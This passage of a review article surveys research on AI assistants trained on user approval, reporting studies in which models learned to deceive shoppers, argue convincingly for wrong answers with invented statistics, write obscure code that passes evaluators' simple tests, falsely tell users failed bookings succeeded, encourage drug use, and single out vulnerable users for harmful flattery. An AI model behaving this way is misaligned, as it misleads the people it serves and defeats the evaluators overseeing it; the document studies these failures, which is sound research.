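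Liang and colleagues also gave the shopping assistants standard tests, with no further training, to see whether they had changed in other ways. On TruthfulQA, where a model chooses between a true answer and a tempting false one, training on immediate feedback lowered accuracy and hindsight training raised it. HaluEval asks a model to say whether a text contains invented content. Before either kind of training, Llama-3-8B got 57% right on question-answering items. It got 50% right after training on immediate feedback and 58% after hindsight training. On summaries, the figures were 58%, 51% and 60%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model trained on immediate feedback had lost nearly all of its modest ability to detect invented content.

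TrustLLM, a set of tests covering areas including hallucination, sycophancy and privacy, gave similar results. In one test, a model judges whether particular uses of personal information are appropriate. The original model's agreement score was 0.615, compared with 0.603 after training on immediate feedback and 0.664 after training on hindsight feedback.

An assistant that learns to lie to shoppers may become dishonest in general, or learning to tell customers "yes, it has that" may just make it say yes more often. The second effect would be enough to lower its score on HaluEval's yes-or-no questions. Most of the gains from hindsight are also small.

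By the time the paper appeared in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, Liang and colleagues had extended it from shopping to the other two services. They also tested the trained shopping assistants on people, who did better with the hindsight version.

### Approval without correctness

Two studies from 2024 had already trained models on approval in other kinds of tasks. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had real people judge the results to test whether RLHF makes a model better at a task or only better at appearing correct.

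The researchers used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, Llama-2-7B read a question about a long passage, picked one of two answers and argued for it. In the second, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs to solve difficult puzzles. For the reading task, they tried two preference models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a preference model for the programming task, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests available. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

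Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgements. The correctness of the outputs barely changed in any of the three set-ups, but approval rose in all of them. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

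| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first of these set-ups, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two answers.

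Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the change. A few gullible people don't explain it either, since between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors after RLHF than before.

Wen and colleagues read the model's outputs from before and after training. Before training, its arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant, or switched partway from supporting one answer to supporting the other. After training, the arguments were consistent, and some quoted invented statistics, which led one evaluator to agree with a wrong answer. The model's programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running simple tests, which the wrong programs now tended to pass. In one example,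 the program written after training passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The evaluator had rejected the program written before training, which passed 58.3% of the full set.

When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not the training method itself.

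However, the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, which is too long to read carefully within the three-minute limit. The result therefore probably applies best to people who rate answers quickly without checking them, as many users do. The error also differs from the one in the shop, because the evaluators already had the evidence in front of them and didn't have to predict anything.

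### Training on simulated thumbs

In the second study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a version of Llama-3-8B that had already had safety training. The model talked to simulated users, who gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings with a method that needs only individually labelled responses, then repeated the cycle with the updated model until the ratings stopped improving.

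The simulated users had four kinds of conversation. Some discussed a personal problem with a therapy chatbot and wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Others wanted to book a ticket when the booking tool was broken, were undecided about trying something harmful, or asked political questions that revealed their own views. The users tended to reward the assistant for encouraging them, agreeing with them or hiding the booking error.

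Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and violence. The booking assistant told users that failed bookings had gone through, and users approved because they couldn't see the failure. Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after this training.

Williams and colleagues accept that it is unrealistic for every user to reward harmful replies, so they repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users doing so. The assistant learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

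Overall ratings would hardly reveal that an assistant was giving harmful replies to a small group of vulnerable users. Suppose those replies raised the thumbs-up rate among the vulnerable 2% from 20% to 90%, and nobody else's ratings changed. The overall rate would rise by 1.4 percentage points, and an A/B test would show a small improvement. The assistant that targeted 2% of users also scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

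The researchers tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety data improved scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests but otherwise did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking conversations, the assistant stopped lying and instead began to talk users out of booking, for example by remarking on the weather at their destination. Users talked out of a trip are even less likely to discover the failed booking than users told it succeeded.

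The conversations about trying something harmful, such as smoking, show that hindsight feedback, collected after someone acts, can still come far too early. These simulated users acted on the advice during the conversation and then rated the assistant's next message. The researchers had made the experience pleasant, so users who took the harmful step gave better ratings, and the assistant learned to leave out the risks. When the users gave their ratings, they knew how their first cigarette had gone but not the consequences that take years to appear.

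Longer delays might create a different problem, because an assistant trained on how users feel a month later has a month to influence how they feel. Williams and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that manipulation would be worst over long periods. They tried training over as many as ten steps of conversation, but the training was unstable and produced no more harmful behaviour than training over one or two. They think better methods would make manipulation more effective. Hindsight simulation avoids part of this risk, because the assistant can't influence the predicted outcome by talking about it.

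The researchers' instructions determined what the simulated users rewarded, so the experiment can't show how many real people reward harmful advice. The researchers also told the model that wrote the user profiles to make the vulnerable users gullible or overdependent, but the results held when the profiles gave the assistant no such hint. The study does show that an assistant can learn during training to identify users who reward harmful advice, if they exist, even when they are rare.

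### What a preference model used in practice rewards

All these experiments used small models, and Llama-2-7B dates from 2023. More capable assistants might be better at misleading people, or their earlier training might make them more resistant to learning to do so. The experiments also usually rewarded only approval, whereas companies combine it with other signals, as OpenAI did in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

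Sharma and colleagues tested one link in this chain with a preference model of the kind Anthropic uses. In Anthropic's feedback data, conversations with disempowerment potential had above-average thumbs-up rates. One might infer that a preference model also favours disempowering responses, and that training an assistant to score well on it makes them more common.

To find out, they had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations whose last message invited a disempowering response, for example by asking the assistant to make a decision for the user. A smaller model, told to be as validating and directive as possible, answered each one ten times. The researchers kept the 360 conversations that drew the most disempowering answers. For each of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses without those instructions, and Opus 4.5 classified each response as disempowering or not.

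The researchers then used *best-of-N sampling*, which takes *N* responses and keeps the one that the preference model scores highest. The preference model has no influence when *N* is 1, and its influence grows with *N*. The largest *N* tested was 32. If the model favoured disempowering responses, they would be selected more often as *N* grew. The preference model was about the size of Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. For comparison, the researchers also simulated one selector that always avoided disempowering responses and another that always chose them.

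Using the real preference model to select responses did not much change the share that were disempowering, although it sometimes selected a disempowering response when a better one was available. Sharma and colleagues point out that raw user feedback would have suggested a stronger preference for disempowerment.

Thumbs ratings and a preference model's scores could differ because the ratings come from different conversations, while the model learns from different responses to the same message. Suppose that among people asking about relationships, those who want a ready-made text approve of 80% of replies, and those who want to think things through approve of 60%, whatever the assistant writes. Ready-made texts will then have a higher thumbs-up rate, because the assistant mostly writes them for the first group. But neither group prefers them to the alternatives, so a preference model trained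 on pairs of responses would not learn to favor them. Training directly on thumbs ratings, as Williams and colleagues did, gives less protection against mistaking this difference between groups for a preference for ready-made texts.

Anthropic's preference model had also learned to give higher scores to honest and harmless responses, which may offset any preference for flattery in the human data. Whether training makes an assistant behave in the ways users rate highly therefore depends on how the company collects its comparisons and what else it rewards.

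The test is only partly reassuring. The conversations were synthetic, and the model that classified the responses sometimes gave different labels to responses with no apparent difference. An average near zero could also result from a preference for flattery in some kinds of conversation and against it in others. Choosing among 32 responses is also fairly weak pressure, because it can only select things that Sonnet 4.5 already says, whereas repeated training can amplify behaviour that was very rare at the start, as it did with the therapy chatbot. And a preference model that doesn't discourage disempowering responses won't correct an assistant that already gives them.

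A disempowering response isn't always bad for the user. In one of the published examples, someone with a report due at five o'clock hasn't eaten, can't think straight and asks the assistant to decide what to do. Both responses say to eat first and then go back to the report. The first gives orders, and the classifier marked it as disempowering. The second makes the same suggestion and asks what sounds doable. The preference model scored the first 0.838 and the second −0.139. By the standard formula, those scores imply a 73% chance that people would choose the orders, which may be a reasonable choice.

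In another example, someone has drafted a text asking a roommate to pay the bills on time and is having second thoughts about sending it. The higher-scoring response (1.026 to 0.626) told them to send it and promised they would feel relieved. The other response also argued for speaking up, but it asked what they were afraid the roommate might say. Someone comparing the two replies can't know whether the promised relief will come, because the roommate hasn't read the message yet.

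## Experiments in which people learn the outcome

Simulated customers can't show how much real people change their minds about advice once they know the result. Liang and colleagues therefore had people use two of their shopping assistants and rate the service before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs. Most other experiments on advice and outcomes measure related things such as trust or confidence, so readers can only infer how ratings would change.

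### Ratings before and after a purchase

The researchers recruited 200 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They compared two assistants, both versions of Llama-3-8B. One was trained on feedback given straight after a conversation, and the other on feedback given after a simulated outcome. The researchers used ten shopping scenarios and randomly gave half the people in each scenario the first assistant and half the second.

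Each participant saw a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a list of products with their features hidden. They could ask the assistant about the required feature, ask about the price, or say they were ready to decide. Participants who didn't buy learned nothing new between the two ratings. After the second rating, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

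| Average result | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rating gap | 1.09 | −0.02 |
| Benefit (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who saw only those would have had no reason to prefer either assistant. Once people knew the outcome, ratings of the first assistant fell by more than a point, while ratings of the second hardly changed. If being asked a second time simply made people harsher, both should have fallen, so the difference between immediate and later ratings depended on the assistant.

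An unsuitable purchase has a benefit score of −1, so the average and spread of the scores limit how many people each assistant can have misled. They imply that about half of the first assistant's users bought something unsuitable, compared with about a tenth of the second's. People who bought nothing had little reason to change their ratings, so the ratings of the first assistant's buyers probably fell by more than 1.09 on average.

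Most buyers who used the second assistant got good news, but its average rating didn't rise. This fits the earlier purchase example, in which the average gap was zero for buyers who heard the truth.

Immediate ratings also predicted benefit better when the assistant was mostly truthful. Among people who used the assistant trained on hindsight, those who gave higher immediate ratings tended to benefit more (*p* = 0.0005). Liang and colleagues found no significant relationship for the other, less truthful assistant (*p* = 0.47). If each test covered all 100 people, these results correspond to correlations of about 0.34 and 0.07, so the immediate rating was a modest guide to benefit for the first assistant and nearly useless for the second. A developer who has only immediate ratings can't tell how well they predict benefit.

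The exact size of the gap probably doesn't carry over to real shopping. The researchers generated the assistants' replies in advance, so participants couldn't challenge a claim or ask for a product page. Participants were also shopping to meet an assigned need, with none of their own money at stake, and the typical participant finished in just under five minutes. A person about to spend $1,400 might check the resolution first and never be misled. If they were misled, they would probably be angrier than someone who had lost nothing.

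The later ratings also couldn't show when advice had wrongly discouraged people from buying, because non-buyers learned nothing. The benefit measure wouldn't have shown this either, because it gives every non-buyer a 0 even when a suitable product was available.

### How feedback changes trust in the next answer

People usually consult the same assistant many times, so learning how earlier advice turned out could change how they judge its later advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

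Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if it were shrunk to the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer.

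In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. In the fifth, it argued against the participant's original answer. Participants saw the correct answer after every conversation in the first experiment but never in the second, which was otherwise the same. The table shows how often participants changed their answers in the fifth conversation.

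| Experiment | Correct answers shown | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much less on an assistant that had been wrong four times. Without it, the assistant's record made no significant difference.

The first two experiments took place at different times, so their participants might have differed in other ways. In the third, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. They also made it harder for the assistant to persuade participants on the last question. This was the question the participant had got right with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Persuasion was less common overall, but it again depended on the assistant's record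 only when participants received feedback.

Half of the groups in the third experiment saw one-line hints that named an answer, instead of having a conversation. Hints persuaded people 17% of the time, compared with 42% for conversations. When people got feedback, they followed the last hint 25% of the time if the earlier hints had been right and 6% of the time if the earlier hints had been wrong. So people can learn to discount a bad source from its results alone.

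Participants seem to have trusted the assistant from the start, and feedback mainly gave them reasons to stop. In the first experiment, when the always-wrong assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The rate rose to 61% in the last conversation, probably because they had been unsure about that question. Even after four corrections, most people still accepted its advice on a subject they knew little about.

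Feedback can also make people too trusting. In the third experiment, 67% of people who had seen the assistant proved right four times then gave up a correct answer on its advice, compared with 38% of people who had received equally accurate advice but no feedback. People who learn how earlier advice turned out can judge how reliable the source has been, but that record is a poor guide to when the source will make its first mistake.

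At the end of each experiment, participants said how likely they would be to follow the assistant's advice in a real situation. This measure is closer to a user rating than persuasion is. In the first experiment, participants who received feedback gave the assistant that had been right 4.1 out of 7 and the one that had been wrong 2.5. Without feedback, the scores were 4.5 and 3.9, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

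People without feedback thought that the always-wrong assistant had made incorrect statements more often than the always-right one (4.0 compared with 3.0 out of 7), but they accepted its answer on the last question just as often. Users may therefore doubt an assistant but still follow its advice, and a developer who measures only whether they follow it will miss those doubts.

People also didn't learn from the feedback why the advice had been wrong. In the first experiment, they rated accidental errors (5.7 out of 7) and deliberate instructions to mislead (5.9) as about equally likely explanations, although only the second was true. A later rating can therefore identify bad advice without helping a developer tell whether a model lacks knowledge or has learned to deceive.

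Knowing something about the subject did help people judge an answer before they saw the correct one, so they were worst at spotting bad advice on the questions where they most needed good advice. Jones and colleagues combined data from all four experiments and estimated that an assistant arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points among people who were 90% confident in their original answer, but only about one point among people who were 50% confident.

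The questions were trivia-like, with definite answers, and participants received feedback within seconds. The researchers point out that real-world feedback can be late, hard to separate from other causes, or absent. Someone who follows an assistant's career advice and fails to get a job may have received bad advice or lost to a stronger candidate.

An earlier study shows how people respond when outcomes are less clear. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, asked 1,511 people to predict how likely couples who had met at speed-dating events were to want a second date. Participants made a prediction, saw one from an AI system, and could then revise their own. Some learned what the couple had actually decided before moving on to the next one. The researchers measured trust by the *weight of advice*, which is how far people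 moved towards the AI's prediction:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{revised prediction} - \text{first prediction}}{\text{AI's prediction} - \text{first prediction}}$$

Suppose someone's first estimate is 40% and the AI's advice is 60%. Moving to 50% gives a weight of 0.5, and adopting the AI's figure gives 1. Moving past the advice to 70% gives 1.5, and moving away from it to 30% gives −0.5.

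Ahn and colleagues chose a task at which AI is better than people, and feedback increased participants' trust in the AI. This effect was larger and more reliable than the effect of explaining how the AI made its predictions. But participants' own predictions became only slightly more accurate, partly because feedback led some people to overshoot the advice and others to go against it. When participants followed the AI and its prediction turned out worse than their own first guess, they trusted it much less for later couples.

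That is often an overreaction. If an AI correctly gives a couple a 60% chance of wanting another date, four in ten such couples still won't want one. Feedback worked better in the experiments by Jones and colleagues because each answer was either right or wrong, and the worst assistant was wrong every time.

### Confidence in wrong answers

Without feedback, people can become very confident in bad advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer.

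The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so people who relied on it could not be sensibly deferring to a better-informed source. Some participants could consult the model and others had no AI. In the last experiment, the model's answer appeared automatically beside each question.

When nothing depended on accuracy, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2%. In the only experiment that measured confidence, people without AI got 28% right and reported an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. People with AI got 10% right and reported an average confidence of 75.9.

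AI also made people much less willing to admit ignorance. In one experiment, participants declined to answer 44% of the questions when they had no AI and 3% when they could consult it. The number of correct answers fell by about two-thirds. Replacing "I don't know" with a wrong answer would not have lowered that number, so some people must have accepted a wrong answer from the AI when they would otherwise have given the right one.

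Small payments improved accuracy slightly among participants with AI. In the experiment that measured confidence, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Paid participants with AI consulted it slightly less often than unpaid ones did (4.9 times out of six, compared with 5.4) and were more accurate (17%, compared with 10%). Their confidence was almost the same, at 73.5.

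These payments give a rough measure of benefit. Based on the average results, people with AI would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, and people without it about 8 cents. Both groups would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. In two further experiments with more prominent reminders of the payments, participants chose "I don't know" somewhat more often, but those with AI still did so on only 7% to 8% of questions.

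Marcoccia and colleagues didn't ask anyone to rate the AI, so they didn't measure a rating gap. But people who are 76% sure of an answer would presumably be satisfied with the advice behind it. The published procedure doesn't include telling participants the correct answers; if they had learned them, their ratings would probably have fallen a lot. Outside an experiment, someone who repeats a wrong answer at a pub quiz will soon learn it was wrong, but someone who was only curious about a film may go on believing it.

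The experiment shows how people respond to wrong advice but does not show how often they receive it. The researchers tried the same questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest one, about a car in an Italian comedy, but they often got the others right. An assistant that is usually correct would often be better if it declined fewer questions. The danger is that its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, so users cannot easily tell them apart.

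### Flattering advice about personal conflicts

Researchers can tell participants the right answer to a question about a film, but they rarely have one for a quarrel with a friend, so experiments on personal advice tend to measure how it changes people's judgements and intentions. The best-known example is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026), which describes three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants.

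In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read either a sycophantic reply, which defended their behavior, or a reply that agreed with the forum. The researchers also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and whether participants believed it came from a human or an AI.

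In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the sycophantic version to treat the person's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other version to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

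People who received sycophantic replies felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in their own. Their willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour, fell by 28% and 21% in the imagined conflicts and by 10% in their own. Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author significantly changed these effects.

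Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint with the same title, which covers two of the three experiments, that people rated the quality of the sycophantic advice about 9% higher, for both imagined conflicts and their own. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. A company comparing the two versions by immediate ratings or intention to return would have picked the one that made people less willing to apologise.

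When participants described the AI in their own words, those who had used the sycophantic version called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as the others did. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, this suggests that people couldn't tell when the AI was being too agreeable. One reason may be that it rarely said outright that the user was right. For example, when a user asked about having deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, a model called this unconventional but attributed it to a sincere wish to understand the relationship.

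This evidence is indirect, because someone can notice that an assistant is being nice to them and still think its verdict is fair. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says that users know models flatter them but miss the effect on their own attitudes. In either case, their ratings would show little sign of a problem. In the experiment that varied the advice's supposed author, sycophancy had stronger effects on people who thought the adviser was more objective.

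It is also hard to tell how much of the difference comes from flattery, because the alternative to the sycophantic AI in the live chats was an AI instructed to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified. People may have rated this AI lower because it was unfairly critical, so a balanced assistant might have scored closer to the sycophantic one on quality. The critical AI may also have made people more willing to apologise than they would have been with no advice.

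It is also uncertain whether the flattered participants made worse decisions. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict is some evidence that an apology was due. But for the live chats, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts and had no independent judgement of who was at fault, so some of those participants may have been right not to apologise.

Cheng and colleagues had participants rate the AI right after reading its reply or finishing the chat, but not after acting on the advice. They asked what participants intended to do about the conflict and didn't follow up to see whether anyone apologised or how the other person reacted. So the study shows that people can prefer advice that makes them less willing to make amends, but not whether they come to regret it.

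The chats were also short. Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University, has found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. More flattery might strengthen the effect, but people might also notice it more easily. Studies that follow people for weeks are better suited to testing these possibilities.

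At the end of the live-chat experiment, the researchers told participants that they had assigned the AI to agree or disagree with them. Asking for a second rating at that point would have given part of the answer by showing whether people still valued the advice. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift when sycophancy becomes visible, just as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere.

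People can learn that the praise was insincere without learning what harm it did. Suppose someone follows the AI's advice not to apologise and the friendship slowly fades. Like the shoppers who bought nothing, they never learn what would have happened if they had acted differently. They may take the friend's silence as proof that the AI was right, and rate the assistant higher than before.

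## Trials that follow people for weeks after the advice

Researchers have to contact people again after the conversation to find out whether they acted on advice about their own lives and what they think of it later. Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, did this in a large trial in July 2025. Two to three weeks later, people who said they had followed GPT-4o's advice valued it more than people who hadn't. This is some evidence that acting on AI advice doesn't usually lead to disappointment, but the trial can't show that following the advice caused people to value it more.

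### How many people followed the advice

The researchers recruited UK adults who broadly matched the census. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they often had trouble sleeping or were overdue for promotion. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine versions of a 20-minute chat. GPT-4o discussed a personal problem in eight versions and a hobby or interest in the ninth, which was the control.

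The eight versions combined three choices about GPT-4o's instructions: whether they included detailed safety guidance or very little, whether they asked for specific, practical advice or the kind a friend might give, and whether they included personal information about the participant. The control chats contained advice too, about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, because GPT-4o tends to make suggestions even when someone is just talking about board games.

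About 95% of participants returned for the second session, and dropout was similar in every group. This is a big advantage over data from a deployed assistant, where users who regret following the advice may never return.

In the first sample of 2,302 people, 75.6% of those who discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who discussed a hobby. A revision in August 2026 enlarged the trial to 6,474 people and added two models. The figures here for the enlarged trial come from two Japanese accounts, 山下's *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査* (2026) and ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026).

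| | First sample | August 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,302 | 6,474 |
| Models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Followed advice on a personal problem | 75.6% | 74.6% to 79.3%, depending on the version of the chat |
| Followed advice from the hobby chat | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| Followed advice on the most severe problems | 62% | 64% |

People followed high-stakes advice about as readily as trivial advice. In the first sample, the researchers used a language model to judge how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each conversation's main suggestion was. More than 60% of participants followed the highest-stakes suggestions (above 65% in the revision). In the revision, people followed advice about health most often (70.9%), then advice about relationships (64.5%) and careers (61.4%). All three figures are below the overall rate, so the researchers must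 have counted people differently in the analysis by topic.

These percentages are self-reported, and some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Others may have done what they were going to do anyway. If GPT-4o tells someone to ask for a pay rise when they have already booked a meeting to do so, they can truthfully say they followed the advice, even though it changed nothing.

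An adviser that people trust more doesn't always have more influence on what they do. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants make a donation decision with real consequences after discussing it with an AI, discussing it with another person or getting no advice. Participants rated the AI advisers as more trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human ones, but donations did not differ between the groups. People may have firmer views about giving to charity than about how to sleep better, so this result doesn't refute the 75.6%, but it does suggest that researchers should check what people do whenever they can.

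Some trials collect records while they are running. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), 81 people completed a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, logging their meals every day and filling in a mood questionnaire every week. The researchers could then compare the first week with the last without asking anyone to remember whether they had followed a suggestion. People can still forget to log a snack, but they are less likely to misjudge how they ate over a whole month than if they had to recall it afterwards.

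### What followers thought of it later

In the second session, Luettgau and colleagues asked participants to answer "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" on a five-point scale. Those who said they had followed the advice answered 0.99 points higher on average than those who said they had not (95% interval 0.91 to 1.08).

The researchers also mention a technical problem with their analysis, which they attribute to having too few answers at the two lowest points of the scale. If they are right, few people firmly denied that the advice had helped.

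In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, by contrast, ratings of the misleading assistant fell by more than a point once people knew the outcome, and Claude conversations in which users expressed regret had low thumbs-up rates. The most likely reason for the difference is the advice itself. The shopping assistant had learned to make false claims, whereas GPT-4o mostly made sensible everyday suggestions, such as going to bed at the same time every night, which people have little reason to regret trying even if they don't work. A filter also replaced any potentially harmful reply from GPT-4o before participants saw it. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 people in the first sample would have seen at least one such reply.

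Participants answered different questions in the two sessions, so the one-point difference does not measure how their ratings changed between sessions. In the first session, they rated how concrete, safe, valuable and surprising the advice was, and whether they intended to follow it. They reported whether it had made them feel better only in the second session. Followers might have thought even more highly of the advice on the first day, in which case their opinion fell but remained above everyone else's.

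The later question also asks about "the advice you followed", which doesn't fit people who hadn't followed any. Some of them may have picked a low or middling answer because no other answer fitted, and this could explain part of the difference even if they had no complaint about the advice.

### Why the difference is not evidence of cause

The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chat, but participants decided for themselves whether to follow the advice. Those who followed it probably differed from the rest in ways that would also affect their later answers. For example, younger people, religious believers and more experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow it, and experienced users may well rate chatbots more favorably in a questionnaire.

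Differences between people could account for the entire one-point gap. Suppose 70% of participants are ready to make a change in their lives and would answer 4 to the later question whether or not they followed the advice. The other 30% would answer 2.2 either way. If 90% of the first group and 40% of the second follow the advice, then 75% of all participants follow it. The followers' average answer is 3.7 and the others' is 2.7. These figures match both the share who followed the advice and the one-point gap, even though following the advice changed nobody's answer.

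How people feel after trying the advice could also affect whether they keep following it, rather than the other way around. Someone who tries a breathing exercise once and feels no better may give up and later report that they didn't follow the advice. Their bad experience then makes not following the advice look worse. People may also rate advice highly to justify having acted on it.

The results from the control group, who discussed hobbies, make it look unlikely that personal advice has a special benefit. Among people who had discussed a personal problem, those who followed the advice gave answers 1.00 point higher than those who didn't. Among people who had discussed a hobby, the difference was 0.98 points. If advice about health, work or relationships did people more good than a suggestion about board games, we would expect a larger difference in the first group. But following either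 kind of advice might help, since trying a suggested walking route could cheer someone up as much as acting on career advice.

### Well-being two to three weeks later

Luettgau and colleagues also measured well-being before the chat, right after it and at the follow-up. They combined 90 questionnaire items on topics including depression, anxiety, mood and social life into a single score. Scores like this usually have a standard deviation close to 1, so a difference of 0.1 is small.

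Immediately after the chat, well-being had risen 0.09 less among people who discussed a personal problem than among people who discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, with a 95% interval from 0.07 in favour of the hobby group to 0.04 in favour of the personal group. The revision reportedly found the same pattern with all three models. Well-being rose after both kinds of conversation but was back near its starting level a few weeks later.

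Talking about a hobby for 20 minutes is, unsurprisingly, more cheerful than talking about one's debts for 20 minutes, so mood straight after a conversation is a poor guide to the value of advice. A developer who judged the chats by mood would have preferred the hobby chats, even though their advantage had gone within three weeks.

Including the quarter of people who ignored the advice can't hide much of a lasting gain among those who followed it. Even at the favourable end of the interval, the average advantage is 0.04, which would be only about 0.05 for each person who followed the advice if all of it went to them.

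A better explanation is that the comparison was demanding, because the control group also talked to a friendly, attentive AI, received suggestions and mostly followed them. Every group had a conversation, so the trial can't show whether advice from GPT-4o is better than no advice. It shows that one conversation about a problem did no more for general well-being than one about a hobby.

The measure may also have been too broad. If GPT-4o helps someone write a good application for a promotion, they might not hear back within three weeks, and getting the promotion would affect only a few of the 90 items. Asking whether the particular problem had improved would have tested the advice more sensitively, although people would still have had to judge how much of the improvement was due to the advice.

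At the follow-up, people who followed the advice had improved by 0.11 more than those who didn't. But as with their higher ratings, this may be because the more motivated people were getting better anyway. The corresponding difference in the hobby group was 0.17.

An average can hide harm to a minority, so the researchers also counted people whose symptoms of depression or anxiety clearly worsened. This happened to around 6% to 8% of participants in each version of the chat, including the one about hobbies. The trial was too small to detect very rare harms, and the researchers deliberately avoided the long, intense conversations that have caused most concern.

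Giving GPT-4o personal information was the only change to its instructions that had a reliable effect. It raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7% and raised well-being at the follow-up by 0.05. Because the researchers assigned this change at random, these results are better evidence of cause than any comparison between people who followed the advice and people who didn't.

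The increase in people following the advice can't plausibly explain the increase in well-being. If it did, an additional 4.1% of people would have produced an average rise of 0.05, so each of them would have gained about 1.2, which is 11 times the difference between followers and non-followers. It seems more likely that the information made the conversation suit people better in general, including many who would have followed the advice anyway. Even with the information, people who discussed a problem ended up no better off than the hobby group.

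### Which immediate ratings predicted following

The trial does show which first-session ratings were a guide to what people later said they did. Luettgau and colleagues used a standard model in which *p* is a person's chance of following the advice:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

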